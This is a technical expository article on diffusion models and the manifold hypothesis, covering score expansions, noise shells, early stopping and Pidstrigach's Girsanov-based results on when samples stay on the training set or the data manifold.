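# Why diffusion models place probability off the data manifold: density bounds, memorisation and generalisation

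## Diffusion models, scores and the manifold hypothesis

A diffusion model generates new data, most often images, by starting from random noise and using a neural network to remove the noise in many small steps. To train the network, engineers add noise to real examples and adjust the network until it predicts the clean examples well. Stable Diffusion generates images this way, and there are also diffusion models for audio, text and molecules.

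A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of D = 3,072 dimensions, and a training set is a set of N such points. Statisticians treat these points as independent draws from an unknown probability distribution, the data distribution, and a good generative model draws new points from it. Almost no point in the space looks like a picture of anything. Real pictures occupy a very thin part of the space, and a model can fail by generating points outside that part or by generating only the N training points.

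### Adding noise and taking it away

The forward process, which turns data into noise, involves no learning. Take a data point x₀ and add Gaussian noise of variance t to every coordinate:

x_t = x₀ + √t · z,

where z is a list of D independent draws from the standard bell curve. At t = 0 the picture is intact, and at a very large t nothing of it is visible. Write p_t for the probability density of the noised data, the function whose integral over a region gives the probability that a noised data point lands there. Many systems use a "variance-preserving" variant, which also shrinks x₀ as the noise grows so that the total variance stays put. The difference is cosmetic here: dividing by the shrinkage factor turns that process into the simpler one, as Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, point out.

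Running the process backwards takes one extra ingredient, the score. The score at x is the gradient of the log-density, ∇ log p_t(x). It is an arrow in the direction in which the log-density of the noised data rises fastest, so it points towards where noisy data are denser. A sampler starts from pure noise at a large t and lowers t by a small amount h at a time, and there are two standard ways to take a step. The random sampler, which approximates a stochastic differential equation (SDE), follows the score and adds a little fresh noise:

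x ← x + h · score + √h · z.

The deterministic sampler approximates an ordinary differential equation (ODE). It goes half as far and adds nothing:

x ← x + (h/2) · score.

To see how these two recipes agree, suppose the data consist of a single point at the origin. The noised data then have variance t in every coordinate, and the score at x is −x/t. The deterministic step multiplies x by 1 − h/(2t), which lowers the variance from t to t − h, ignoring terms in h². The random step multiplies x by 1 − h/t, which lowers the variance to t − 2h, and then adds fresh noise of variance h, which brings it back up to t − h. In general, with the exact score and infinitely fine steps, both samplers reproduce p_t at every noise level and the data distribution at t = 0, although the deterministic paths are smooth and the random ones are jagged.

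*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways in which actual samplers fall short of this: they start from a plain Gaussian instead of the true noised distribution, follow a learned score instead of the exact one, and take steps of finite size. The deterministic sampler does not damp errors caused by the learned score, while the fresh noise in the random sampler removes part of them. However, the random sampler has a larger error from its finite steps.

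For data on a thin surface, the score grows without limit as t goes to zero, so practitioners commonly choose to stop denoising at some small positive t. The literature calls this "early stopping", and uses the same term for the separate practice of ending the network's training early.

### Learning the score by denoising

Nobody can compute the score directly, because nobody knows the data distribution. An old identity gets around the difficulty:

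score at x = ( E[x₀ | x_t = x] − x ) / t.

The term E[x₀ | x_t = x] is the expected clean point, the average of all the clean points that could have produced the noisy point x, each weighted by its probability given x. The proof starts from the density p_t(x), which is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible x₀. The gradient of each bump is the bump itself times (x₀ − x)/t. Dividing the average of these gradients by p_t(x) turns the bumps into the weights used in the expected clean point. Statisticians call the result Tweedie's formula. Robbins published it in 1956 and credited Tweedie, and according to Mirafzali and Marinescu the version for Gaussian noise goes back to Miyasawa in 1961.

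By this identity, one random sampler step moves x a fraction h/t of the way towards the expected clean point and then adds noise. One deterministic step moves x half as far.

Training exploits the identity through a loss, which Vincent introduced in 2011 under the name denoising score matching. Draw a clean example x₀, add noise to get x_t, and compare the network's output s(x_t, t) with the arrow from the noisy point back to the clean one, divided by t:

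loss = E ‖ s(x_t, t) − (x₀ − x_t)/t ‖².

A single arrow is a poor guide to the score, because many clean points could have produced the same noisy point. But the average squared error is smallest when the network outputs the mean of the arrows given the noisy point, and that mean is the score. A network trained only on pairs of noisy points and their clean originals therefore approximates the score, which depends on the whole distribution.

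Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, built an image generator on this loss. They trained one network at ten noise levels, from t = 1 down to t = 0.0001 for pixel values between 0 and 1, and multiplied each level's loss by t. Without that factor, the low noise levels would dominate the total loss, because the arrows have length of about √(D/t). They also tried training at the lowest level alone, but the network did not generate reasonable images. At such a small t, training provides almost no information about the score in the empty regions where a sampler begins.

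### The manifold hypothesis and a circle

Researchers usually describe the thin part of space that holds real data using the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that the data lie on a smooth surface whose dimension k is much smaller than D. This surface is called the data manifold, and k is the number of independent ways a data point can vary and still be realistic.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues collect three arguments for the manifold hypothesis. First, drawing pixel values uniformly at random would in practice never produce a natural image, yet any natural image can be deformed slightly and remain natural. Images are therefore sparse in their space but vary smoothly. Second, kernel density estimation, a standard method of estimating a distribution, generally needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension D of the full space, but only exponentially with k when the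 data lie on a k-dimensional manifold. Generative models succeed on images, so they must need far fewer examples than the full dimension would require. Third, direct estimates of the dimension of common image datasets are all orders of magnitude below the number of pixels.

This is good evidence for low dimension but weaker evidence for a smooth surface, since a dimension estimate counts directions of variation and does not test for corners. The survey lists ways to relax the hypothesis: the dimension might change from place to place, the set might have singular points, or the data might concentrate near a manifold without lying exactly on it. The exact version remains the usual starting point because it is the easiest to reason about, and most of the theorems assume it.

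The running example is a circle of radius 1 in the plane, so D = 2 and k = 1. Each point on the circle has one tangential direction, along the circle, and one normal direction, straight in or out. For images, k is far below D, so nearly every direction at a data point is normal, and random noise mostly pushes an image off the manifold and hardly moves it along. The circle lacks this imbalance, so conclusions drawn from pictures in the plane may not carry over to images.

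The projection sends a point to its nearest point on the manifold. For the circle, this means moving along the radius to the curve. The projection is defined everywhere except at the centre, which is equally far from every point of the circle. The reach of a manifold is the largest r such that every point less than r from the manifold has a unique nearest point on it, so the circle has reach 1. The tube of radius h is all points within distance h of the manifold, which for the circle is the ring between radii 1 − h and 1 + h.

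Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017) prove in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* that either the sharpest bend in a manifold or its narrowest bottleneck, a place where two separate stretches nearly touch, always determines its reach, an idea they credit to Federer. For the circle, both features give a reach of 1, since its radius of curvature is 1 and opposite points lie 2 apart. A peanut-shaped curve with a waist 0.2 wide has a reach of at most 0.1, however gently it bends elsewhere.

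Theorems about diffusion models assume a positive reach because, outside the tube it defines, a point may have no unique nearest point on the data manifold. Even inside the tube, the projection becomes more sensitive to small changes in position as distance from the manifold grows. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020) shows that in a tube of radius h around a manifold of reach r, projection stretches distances by a factor of at most r/(r − h). Nearby points on the inner edge of the ring around the circle attain this bound. At radius 0.1, projection makes the distance between two such points ten times as large.

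This geometry connects to the score through the expected clean point, x + t · score. In *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that at low noise, and within half the reach of the manifold, this point equals the projection of x up to an error of order t. They assume a compact smooth manifold without boundary and a smooth density along it that is bounded away from zero. For uniform data on the unit circle at t = 0.01, the point (1.2, 0) has the expected clean point (0.996, 0), slightly inside the projection (1, 0). *Landing with the Score* (Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to obtain approximate projections from a trained score network, and then uses those projections to search for the best point on a manifold known only through samples.

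At the centre of the circle, the expected clean point is, by symmetry, the centre itself, and the score is zero. An average of points on a curved surface need not lie on the surface, so a perfect denoiser can return a point unlike any in the data.

### Density on a surface and density around it

Data that lie on a surface can have a density along the surface but not in the surrounding space. For example, if probability is spread evenly round the unit circle, its density is 1/(2π), or about 0.16, per unit of length, but it has no density per unit of area. Such a density would have to be zero off the circle, where there are no data, and the circle itself has zero area, so the integral over the plane would be 0 instead of 1. The same argument applies to a k-dimensional manifold in D dimensions when k < D. Without a density in the surrounding space, there is no score there either.

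Song and Ermon ran into this problem when they trained a network to estimate the score of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They used a variant of score matching that needs no added noise, and the loss fell at first and then fluctuated. After they added Gaussian noise of variance 0.0001 to the images, which the human eye can hardly detect, the loss converged.

Adding noise removes the problem for any data. The noised density p_t(x) is an average of Gaussians, each of which is positive everywhere, so p_t is also positive everywhere for every t above zero. It can still be extremely small far from the data. For the circle at t = 0.01, the density per unit of area is about 0.64 on the circle and about 3 × 10⁻²¹ at its centre, so fewer than one noised point in 10¹⁸ lands within 0.1 of the centre.

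A sampler that follows the exact score and stops early, at some t above zero, automatically has positive density off the data manifold, so a proof that a diffusion model has this property is uninformative. Kharitenko and colleagues remark that the output of a pretrained diffusion model typically has essentially the whole space as its support (the smallest closed set that carries all of the probability). A model with a density also puts zero probability exactly on the manifold, because a manifold has zero volume, so strictly speaking every sample it generates is off the manifold. Both properties hold for good and bad models alike. The models differ in how much probability they place beyond a given distance δ from the manifold, and in where they place it.

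The choice of how to measure the difference between distributions matters for the same reason. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to one region. It equals 1 between the circle's data and their noised version, however small the noise, because the data distribution gives the circle probability 1 and the noised distribution gives it 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other, is at most 0.125 when t = 0.01 and shrinks to zero with the noise. Results about data on manifolds tend to use the Wasserstein distance or compare the model's output with slightly noised data.

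### Copies, new points and points off the manifold

A generated sample can be a copy of a training point, a new point on the manifold, or a point off it. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with two thresholds. A sample is hallucinated if the data density at that point is at most ε, which is zor a tiny number. Of the remaining points, those within a fixed distance of some training point form the memorisation region, and the rest form the generalisation region.

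For data exactly on a manifold, there is no density in the surrounding space to compare with ε, so the paper uses an "effective" density that it defines fairly loosely. The natural substitute is to count a sample as off the manifold when it lies outside a tube of some chosen radius around the manifold. Suppose eight training points are equally spaced on the circle, one of them at (1, 0), with a tube radius of 0.05 and a copying distance of 0.1. A sample at (0.99, 0.03) is then a copy. A sample on the circle halfway between two neighbouring training points is about 0.39 from each and is new. A sample at the centre is a hallucination, and so is one at (1.08, 0), although most people would call it a noisy copy. Under the definition, hallucinations are removed before copies are identified, so with these thresholds a little leftover noise is enough to change the label.

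A diffusion model memorises when it generates copies or near-copies of training points. It hallucinates when it generates samples where the true data have zero or negligible density. The usual example is a picture of a hand with six fingers. *When to Lock Attention* (2026), a paper on video diffusion, takes this definition of hallucination from Aithal and colleagues (2024). It has little to do with the false statements that people call hallucinations in chatbots.

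The three regions fill the space without overlap, so any method that removes hallucinations must move their probability elsewhere, and part of it may go to copies. Bhosale and colleagues therefore measure both hallucinations and copies. The measurements are cruder than the definitions. On their dataset of hands, human annotators decide what counts as a hallucination. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, count a generated image as a copy when a separate neural network rates its similarity to some training image above 0.6. Neither procedure measures distance to a manifold, so a theorem about tubes and an experiment on images of hands can both be correct without describing exactly the same thing.

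Marion and Wu also define two properties of a whole model. Novelty means the model does not copy its training data, and fidelity means its samples match the true data distribution. Generalisation requires both. Pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while a model that copies has high fidelity but no novelty. Fidelity also requires more than staying on the manifold. A model that drew all its samples from one short arc of the circle, midway between two training points, would produce no copies and no hallucinations, but it would still have low fidelity because it would miss the rest of the circle.

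A diffusion model that minimises its training loss exactly should only produce copies of its training data. The data distribution is unknown, so in practice the denoising loss is averaged over the N training points. The function that minimises this average is the score of the noised training set, whose density is a sum of bumps centred on the training points. A sampler that follows this score down to t = 0 ends on those points. Marion and Wu stress how far this departs from ordinary supervised learning, where a network can fit its training examples perfectly and still predict well on new ones. Yet trained diffusion models do generate new images. Large models reproduce training images in some regimes, as Mirafzali and Marinescu report, but these models also generate new images, some good and some with flaws such as six-fingered hands. Apart from sampler errors, everything a trained model generates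 beyond copies, good or bad, comes from the network's failure to minimise its loss.

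## How much probability lies off the manifold when the score is exact

Here, the exact score means the score of the true data distribution, not that of the training set. A sampler that follows this score and stops at noise variance t generates real data with Gaussian noise of variance t still on it. This noise alone puts samples some distance from the manifold, so only distance beyond that in a trained model's samples needs another explanation.

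### The density of noised data

Start with a flat manifold, a k-dimensional plane in D dimensions, and let q be the data's density along it. Split a noised point x into k coordinates along the plane and D − k coordinates perpendicular to it. The perpendicular coordinates are pure noise, independent of the rest, so the density is a product:

p_t(x) = (2πt)^(−(D−k)/2) · exp(−δ²/2t) · q_t(π(x)).

Here δ is the distance from x to the plane, π(x) is the projection of x onto the plane, and q_t is q blurred along the plane by noise of variance t. The formula is exact at every noise level. When t is small, q_t is close to q, so the density at x is approximately q(π(x)) times a Gaussian factor in δ.

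On a curved manifold the product is only approximate. At small t, only the Gaussian bumps centred on clean points near the projection contribute noticeably to p_t(x), so Laplace's method can approximate the integral by replacing the exponent near its peak with a quadratic. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) use this method in *When Scores Learn Geometry* and get the flat formula with one extra factor for curvature. Sakamoto and Sakamoto (2026), in *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, write this factor as 1/√det(I − A), where the k × k matrix A is the manifold's curvature towards x multiplied by the distance δ.

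For uniform data on the unit circle, the factor is 1/√r at distance r from the centre. At t = 0.01, the density per unit of area is about 0.096 at radius 0.8 and 0.078 at radius 1.2, although both are 0.2 from the circle. The density is higher at the inner point because the circle curves around it. But a thin ring at radius 1.2 has more area than an equally thin ring at radius 0.8, and even in two dimensions this outweighs its lower density. The probability per unit of radius is 0.59 at 1.2 and 0.48 at 0.8.

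### Most noised points lie in a shell

In high dimensions this disagreement becomes enormous. For a flat manifold, δ² is a sum of D − k squared noise values, each with mean t. The sum has mean t(D − k) and standard deviation t√(2(D − k)). The distance itself is therefore close to

δ ≈ √(t(D − k)),

with a spread of about √(t/2), however many normal directions there are. Noised points form a shell around the manifold, and the shell gets thinner relative to its radius as D − k grows. Jiang, He and Ma (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Guidance via Curvature-Adaptive Tubular Correction*, state the result for uniform data on a locally flat manifold and credit it to Chung and colleagues.

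For a flat manifold with t = 0.01 and D − k = 100, noised points typically lie at a distance of √(0.01 × 100) = 1 from the manifold, with a spread of 0.07. At distance 1 the density is e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², times its value at the nearest point on the manifold. Yet about 99.5% of the noised points lie between 0.8 and 1.2 from the manifold, and the chance of landing within 0.5 of it is about 10⁻¹⁵.

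The greater volume away from the manifold more than compensates for the lower density. In 100 normal directions, the volume of a thin shell at distance δ grows as δ⁹⁹, so a shell at distance 1 has 10⁹⁹ times the volume of an equally thin shell at distance 0.1. Its density is lower by a factor of only about 3 × 10²¹, so it holds about 3 × 10⁷⁷ times as much probability. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but we should expect about 600 heads because vastly more sequences have close to that number.

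The density at a point therefore differs from the probability of a region. In this example, even a rule that rejects only points whose density is below 10⁻¹⁵ of the value on the manifold would reject about 99% of what a perfect sampler generates at t = 0.01. For the same reason, a lower bound on the density at a point does not by itself determine how much probability lies nearby.

A fixed tube radius that seems generous for a circle can exclude images that look almost identical to clean ones. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values and lies on a manifold with k = 30. Noise of variance 0.0001, which Song and Ermon found to be almost invisible, changes each value by roughly 0.01 but moves the image about 0.55 from the manifold.

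The shell a sample lies in also indicates its noise level. If t doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 in the flat example, the typical distance goes from 1 to 1.41, and the two shells barely overlap. *The Geometry of Noise* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar, 2026) uses this separation to explain how one network can denoise at every level without taking the level as an input.

### The score at small noise

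Taking the logarithm of the flat formula and then its gradient gives the score:

score at x = (π(x) − x)/t + ∇ log q_t(π(x)).

The normal term, (π(x) − x)/t, points straight at the plane. The density term points along the plane, towards denser data. On a flat manifold the two are perpendicular, so a sampler's motion towards the plane does not interfere with its motion along it. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that on a curved manifold the two motions interact in a way that depends on the curvature.

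For a curved manifold at small noise, the expansion is

score at x = (π(x) − x)/t + density term + curvature term + terms that vanish with t.

Only the normal term grows as t shrinks. On the manifold, the density term is the gradient of log q along the surface. The curvature term is k/2 times the mean curvature vector, which points towards the inside of the bend. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) finds the same curvature term.

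For uniform data on the circle, the density term is zero and the curvature term points inwards with length 1/(2r). At the point (1.2, 0) with t = 0.01, the normal term has length 20 and the curvature term adds 0.42. Multiplied by t, the curvature term shifts the expected clean point inwards by 0.004, from (1, 0) to (0.996, 0). The crest of the noised density, where the score is zero, also lies slightly inside the circle, at radius 0.995. *Curvature-driven manifold fitting under unbounded isotropic noise* (2026) uses the same expansion to prove that a method for fitting a surface to noisy points recovers the manifold up to an error of order t.

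### What the expansion assumes

Li and colleagues assume that the manifold is compact, has no boundary and is four times continuously differentiable, and that the density along it is strictly positive with a continuous first derivative. Under these assumptions, their expansion of the log-density holds uniformly in a sufficiently narrow tube around the manifold. This does not automatically give an expansion of the score, because a small error in the log-density can have a steep gradient.

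Liu, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Improving the Euclidean Diffusion Generation of Manifold Data*, expand the score directly. They require a unique nearest point, data with a finite average length, and a bound M on how fast the manifold's tangential directions turn. Off the manifold, each coordinate of x must also differ from that of its projection by less than 1/(D²M). With D = 3,072 and M = 1, this limit is about 10⁻⁷, whereas even Song and Ermon's faint noise changes each pixel value by about 0.01. As stated, the theorem therefore covers image models only at noise levels far below any in use. The limit probably comes more from the method of proof than from the behaviour of the score, since the normal term has the same form at every distance from a flat manifold.

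Zhang and colleagues give a more practical condition. If √(tD) is below the reach, then with high probability noised points stay where the projection is unique. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, adding noise of variance 0.01 to points on the unit circle in 101-dimensional space moves them about 1 away from the circle, which equals its reach. But 99 of the 100 normal directions are perpendicular to the circle's plane, and moving along them does not change the nearest point, so the projection is as well behaved as it was in the plane.

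The expansion fails at points that have several nearest points on the manifold. At the centre of the circle, the factor 1/√r is infinite, while the true density is tiny. For points with finitely many nearest points, Sakamoto and Sakamoto derive a replacement in which the score is a weighted average of vectors pointing towards the nearest parts of the manifold. The weights switch from one part to another within a layer whose thickness is of order t.

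### Why the score blows up

As t goes to zero, the noised density falls from a very high value on the manifold to almost nothing over a shorter and shorter distance, so its logarithm becomes steeper. The score is the slope of that logarithm, and at a fixed point off the manifold its length grows as 1/t.

A sampler, however, moves toward the manifold as it removes noise. At the typical distance √(t(D − k)), the normal term has length √((D − k)/t), which grows only as 1/√t. *SSI-DM* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this growth along sampling paths, both for a point cloud with a computable exact score and for a pretrained CIFAR-10 model. For the point cloud, it also reports that a trained network had large relative errors near zero noise.

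The density term does not grow in this way. The 2022 paper *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* proves that the ratio of the score's tangential part to its normal part goes to zero as t does. For example, when data lie on the circle in 101 dimensions with density (1 + ½ cos θ)/(2π) at angle θ, the tangential part never exceeds about 0.58 in length. This part holds all the information about where on the circle data are common. At t = 0.01 the normal part typically has length 100, so a 1% error in it is larger than the entire tangential part.

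The position of the manifold enters the log-density at order 1/t, while the density along the manifold enters at order 1, which Li and colleagues call a separation of scales. They argue that a model can therefore place its samples near the manifold with a much less accurate score than it needs to get their distribution right.

### What ending sampling early leaves behind

The growing score makes the last part of sampling difficult. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues point out that stopping at a small positive noise level makes the score's slope finite but still very steep, so the numerical problem remains stiff. A small displacement across the manifold changes the score greatly, and steps that are too long overshoot.

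With an exact score, stopping sampling early at variance t leaves the shell described above. In *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds*, Fu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) bound the resulting Wasserstein distance from the true data by a constant times √(tD). When k is far below D, this bound cannot be improved much, because turning the output back into data requires moving each point at least its distance to the manifold, which averages about √(t(D − k)). Nearly all of the error is therefore displacement off the manifold. Fu and colleagues choose a stopping level that falls as the number of training examples grows, so that the leftover noise does not dominate the error from learning.

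A final denoising step can remove most of this displacement. The sampler replaces x with its expected clean point, x + t · score, which at low noise is close to the projection of x onto the manifold. This step must add no fresh noise, because a random step of the same size would put back noise of variance t.

Suppose the flat example has 10 tangential directions as well as its 100 normal ones. At t = 0.01 the leftover noise has a typical length of 1 across the manifold and 0.32 along it. The final step removes all the displacement across the manifold but barely changes the displacement along it, so the result is a point on the manifold about 0.3 from the data point that the noise displaced. The samples therefore follow a slightly blurred version of the data distribution.

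On a curved manifold, a small normal displacement remains after the final step. In the earlier example of the circle in the plane, with t = 0.01 and a tube of radius 0.05, about 62% of the samples lie outside the tube before the final step, even though the score is exact. After it, almost all of them lie about 0.005 inside the circle, and fewer than one in 10¹⁸ is outside the tube. Adding this one step to a sampler can therefore reduce the number of samples counted as off the manifold from a majority to almost none.

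The deterministic sampler does much the same thing gradually. With the exact score on a flat manifold, it shrinks the distance to the manifold in proportion to √t, so lowering t from 0.01 to 0.0001 brings each point ten times closer. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He, 2026) analyses a sampler that takes random steps down to a moderate noise level and deterministic steps after that, and treats the deterministic stage as an approximate projection. When the equations of the manifold are known, as they are in many scientific problems, a sampler can project exactly. Liu and colleagues add such a step to their sampler.

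An error of length e in the network's score moves the final point by t · e, which is small when t is small. In the example with 100 normal directions, a 1% error in the score has length 1 and moves the final point by 0.01, compared with a distance of 1 from the manifold before the final step. If a sample is still far from the manifold after that step, there must be another cause, such as a much larger error in the score or a position almost equally near to several parts of the manifold.

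## When generated samples keep exactly the support of the data

A trained network's score is never exact, but for a large class of errors the samples still lie on the data manifold. Pidstrigach (2022), in *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds*, proved that a stochastic sampler run all the way to t = 0 can start from the wrong noise distribution, follow a wrong score, and still end exactly on the support of the data. These errors only change how often it ends in each part of the support.

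The proofs show that the distributions of the samples and the data are equivalent, which means that they give probability zero to exactly the same sets. This is slightly stronger than having equal supports. For example, if the data are spread smoothly round a circle, every single point has probability zero. An equivalent sampler therefore stays on the circle, can reach every arc, and has probability zero of hitting any particular training point exactly.

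### Starting from the wrong noise

In practice, samplers start from a plain Gaussian instead of p_T, the distribution of the fully noised data, where T is the largest noise variance. By Pidstrigach's first theorem, this substitution leaves the support of the generated samples unchanged, provided the score is exact and the Gaussian and p_T are equivalent, which they always are because both have positive density everywhere.

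The proof uses the paths traced by gradually adding noise to data points, up to variance T. The exact sampler, started from p_T, generates these paths in reverse. For a sampler with a different starting density, each path is weighted by the ratio of that density to p_T at the path's noisy end. The weights change how common each path is but create no new paths, so every reversed path still ends at a data point.

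This theorem also limits the error in the frequencies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and samples is at most the divergence between p_T and the Gaussian that replaced it. Another of Pidstrigach's bounds shows that, for uniform data on the unit circle and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as p_T, this second divergence is at most log(1 + 1/(2T)). At T = 100 this is about 0.005, so the probability of any arc differs between samples and data by at most 0.05.

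The same argument holds for the empirical score, which is the score of the noised training set. A sampler that starts from any Gaussian noise and follows the exact empirical score ends on training points, so starting from the wrong noise cannot explain why trained models generate new images.

### Reweighting the paths when the score is wrong

Now suppose that the network's score is the exact score plus an error e, which can depend on position and noise level. A step of the exact sampler takes x to x + h · score + √h · z. The faulty sampler can make the same move, but it needs a different noise draw, z − √h · e. The bell curve gives the probability density of each draw, and their ratio is

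exp( √h · e·z − h‖e‖²/2 ).

Multiply these ratios over all the steps of a path and let the steps shrink. The result is the Girsanov weight of the path:

weight = exp( ∫ e·dB − ½ ∫ ‖e‖² dt ),

where dB stands for the small random pushes √h · z. A path gets a large weight if its random pushes happened to point in the direction of the error, because the faulty sampler generates such paths more often. *Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling* (2026) motivates Girsanov's theorem with the same product of ratios.

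For bounded errors, and many others, this reweighting works at every noise level above zero, and the weights average 1. The difficulty comes at t = 0, where the exact score is infinite off the support. As t falls, the weight may concentrate on fewer and fewer paths. In the limit, every path of the exact sampler can end up with weight zero, and the faulty sampler then follows entirely different paths, which may end anywhere. Pidstrigach's second theorem assumes that this does not happen. In technical terms, the weights must form a uniformly integrable martingale. Novikov's condition is enough to guarantee it:

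E exp( ½ ∫ ‖e‖² dt ) < ∞.

Under this condition, the faulty sampler's output is equivalent to the distribution whose score the network approximates.

Every bounded error satisfies this condition, because if ‖e‖ never exceeds M, the expectation is at most exp(M²T/2), which is finite. For instance, an error of 1 in each of the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour picture has length about 55, and with T = 1 the expectation is e¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁷. The theorem still applies because it only requires the expectation to be finite, so we cannot use it to judge whether the samples resemble the data in any practical sense.

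### The true score and the empirical score

The theorem applies to any distribution that we can noise, including the true data distribution and the empirical distribution of the training set. If the network's error against the true score satisfies Novikov's condition, its samples lie on the data manifold and cover all of it. If its error against the empirical score satisfies the condition, every sample is a training point.

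These two conclusions contradict each other when the data have a smooth density along a manifold, because the training set then has probability zero under the data distribution. So no network can satisfy both conditions, and a network that generates anything new must have unbounded error against the empirical score as the noise goes to zero.

This requirement is odd because training reduces the same error. Pidstrigach recommends making the average squared error small while keeping the average in Novikov's condition infinite. Both are possible because rare, large errors near zero noise can make the average of the exponential infinite while adding little to the training loss, which usually gives those noise levels little weight.

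As t goes to zero, the empirical score grows as 1/t at any fixed point outside the training set, and the true score does the same at any fixed point off the manifold. A network with bounded output therefore has an unbounded error against both scores, and Pidstrigach's theorem then does not determine where its samples end up. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain that practitioners often divide the network's output by the standard deviation of the noise, which lets the learned score grow too.

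### One training point

If the training set is a single point at 0 on a line, the exact score is −x/t. Following this score gives a Brownian bridge, a random walk conditioned to reach a fixed point at a fixed time. Mirafzali and Marinescu give the same drift for the bridge.

Each step multiplies x by 1 − h/t. By the time the sampler has come down from noise level s to level t, these factors have shrunk any displacement present at s by t/s. The starting position shrinks by t/T, and the random pushes add up to a variance of

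∫ (t/s)² ds = t − t²/T,

with s running from t to T. Both vanish at t = 0, and the sampler ends exactly at 0.

Now add a constant error c to the score. Its pushes also shrink by t/s, so together they displace the sampler by

∫ c · (t/s) ds = c · t · log(T/t).

With c = 3 and T = 1, the displacement is 0.14 at t = 0.01, 0.003 at t = 0.0001, and zero at t = 0. However large c is, the pull towards the training point eventually exceeds it.

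Suppose instead that the network cannot represent an infinite score and learns −x/(t + ε), where ε is a small positive number. As t approaches 0, the learned score approaches −x/ε. Displacements now shrink only by a factor of (t + ε)/(s + ε), so part of each remains at the end. The samples follow a Gaussian centred at 0 with variance very close to ε. This is because −x/(t + ε) is the exact score for data that are Gaussian with variance ε before noise is added, so the sampler generates those data.

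The error of the capped score is εx/(t(t + ε)), which is unbounded as t goes to zero. The sampler could not leave the training point if the error were bounded. But the samples are only blurred copies of that point, and with ε = 0.0001 the blur is as faint as the noise that Song and Ermon added to their images. An unbounded error is therefore necessary for novelty but not sufficient.

A final denoising step does not remove this blur. If the sampler stops at t and moves to the expected clean point given by the capped score, it multiplies x by ε/(t + ε). This factor is close to 1 when t is far below ε, so the step barely changes x. With the constant error c, the same step moves x to t · c, almost exactly on the training point.

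The cap barely increases the usual training loss. When the loss is weighted by the customary factor t and integrated over all noise levels, it exceeds its minimum by only about ε per coordinate, whereas without that factor the excess is infinite.

### What happened on CIFAR-10

In 2022, Pidstrigach tested these predictions on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images are few enough to compute the empirical score directly, and compared that score with DDPM++, a pretrained network that Song and colleagues published in 2021.

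In one experiment, 1,000 paths started from the zero vector. The average distance to the nearest training image fell to zero with the empirical score but stayed well above zero with the pretrained network. In another experiment, Pidstrigach added 1 to every coordinate of the empirical score. This error pushed every pixel value up, so the samples were almost entirely white, but each one shown was still nearly identical to some training image, at a distance of about 0.07. Subtracting 1 gave nearly black training images.

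A distance of 0.07 over 3,072 pixel values is about 0.0013 per value, less than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The theorem gives a distance of exactly zero only for infinitely fine steps down to zero noise. Leftover noise of variance 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ would be enough to explain the difference.

Pidstrigach also estimated the expectation in Novikov's condition from 12,000 simulated paths. The estimate did not blow up for an empirical score with a constant error of ½ per coordinate, but it did for the pretrained network as the noise approached zero. The network's average distance from the empirical score was very small at high noise and also blew up near zero noise.

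These results fit the theory, but the exploding estimate is weak evidence by itself, because no finite number of simulations can show that an expectation is infinite. Pidstrigach also notes that the Girsanov weights are extremely uneven, with most of them tiny and a few enormous, so estimates based on them are unreliable. The reverse argument is stronger, since the network generates new images and its error must therefore violate the condition. Distance from the nearest training image is also limited as evidence, because it does not distinguish new images from blurred copies. The capped score in the example above also produces samples at a distance from the training images.

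### Errors that grow, and steps of finite size

Novikov's condition guarantees that the samples keep the support, but it is much stronger than necessary. *Sampling Multimodal Distributions with the Vanilla Score* (2023) uses a version of Girsanov's theorem, due to Chen and colleagues, that requires only the expected value of ∫‖e‖² dt to be finite, rather than the expected value of its exponential. Even this weaker condition isn't necessary, because the expected value can be infinite without any sample leaving the training set.

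The one-point example shows why. If the error grows as c/t^γ, always in the same direction, it displaces the sampler by about (c/γ) · t^(1−γ), which vanishes at t = 0 for every γ between 0 and 1. When γ is at least ½ but less than 1, ∫‖e‖² dt is infinite and the Girsanov weights collapse, so the sampler with the error follows entirely different paths from the exact one, but both end at the training point. At γ = 1, the sampler with the error ends a distance c from the training point.

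Liao (2026) proved in *Terminal Localization of Empirical Reverse Diffusions under Singular Score Errors* that the same threshold holds for any finite training set and any starting distribution. If score errors grow more slowly than 1/t by some fixed power, every sample ends on a training point, but errors of size κ/t can move the endpoint off the training set, however small κ is. In simulations with training points at −1 and 1, an error growing as t^(−3/4) left samples a median distance of 0.0017 from the training set at the last recorded noise level, and the distance was still falling. With an error growing as 1/t, switched on near the end, the distance levelled off at 0.02, as the theory predicts.

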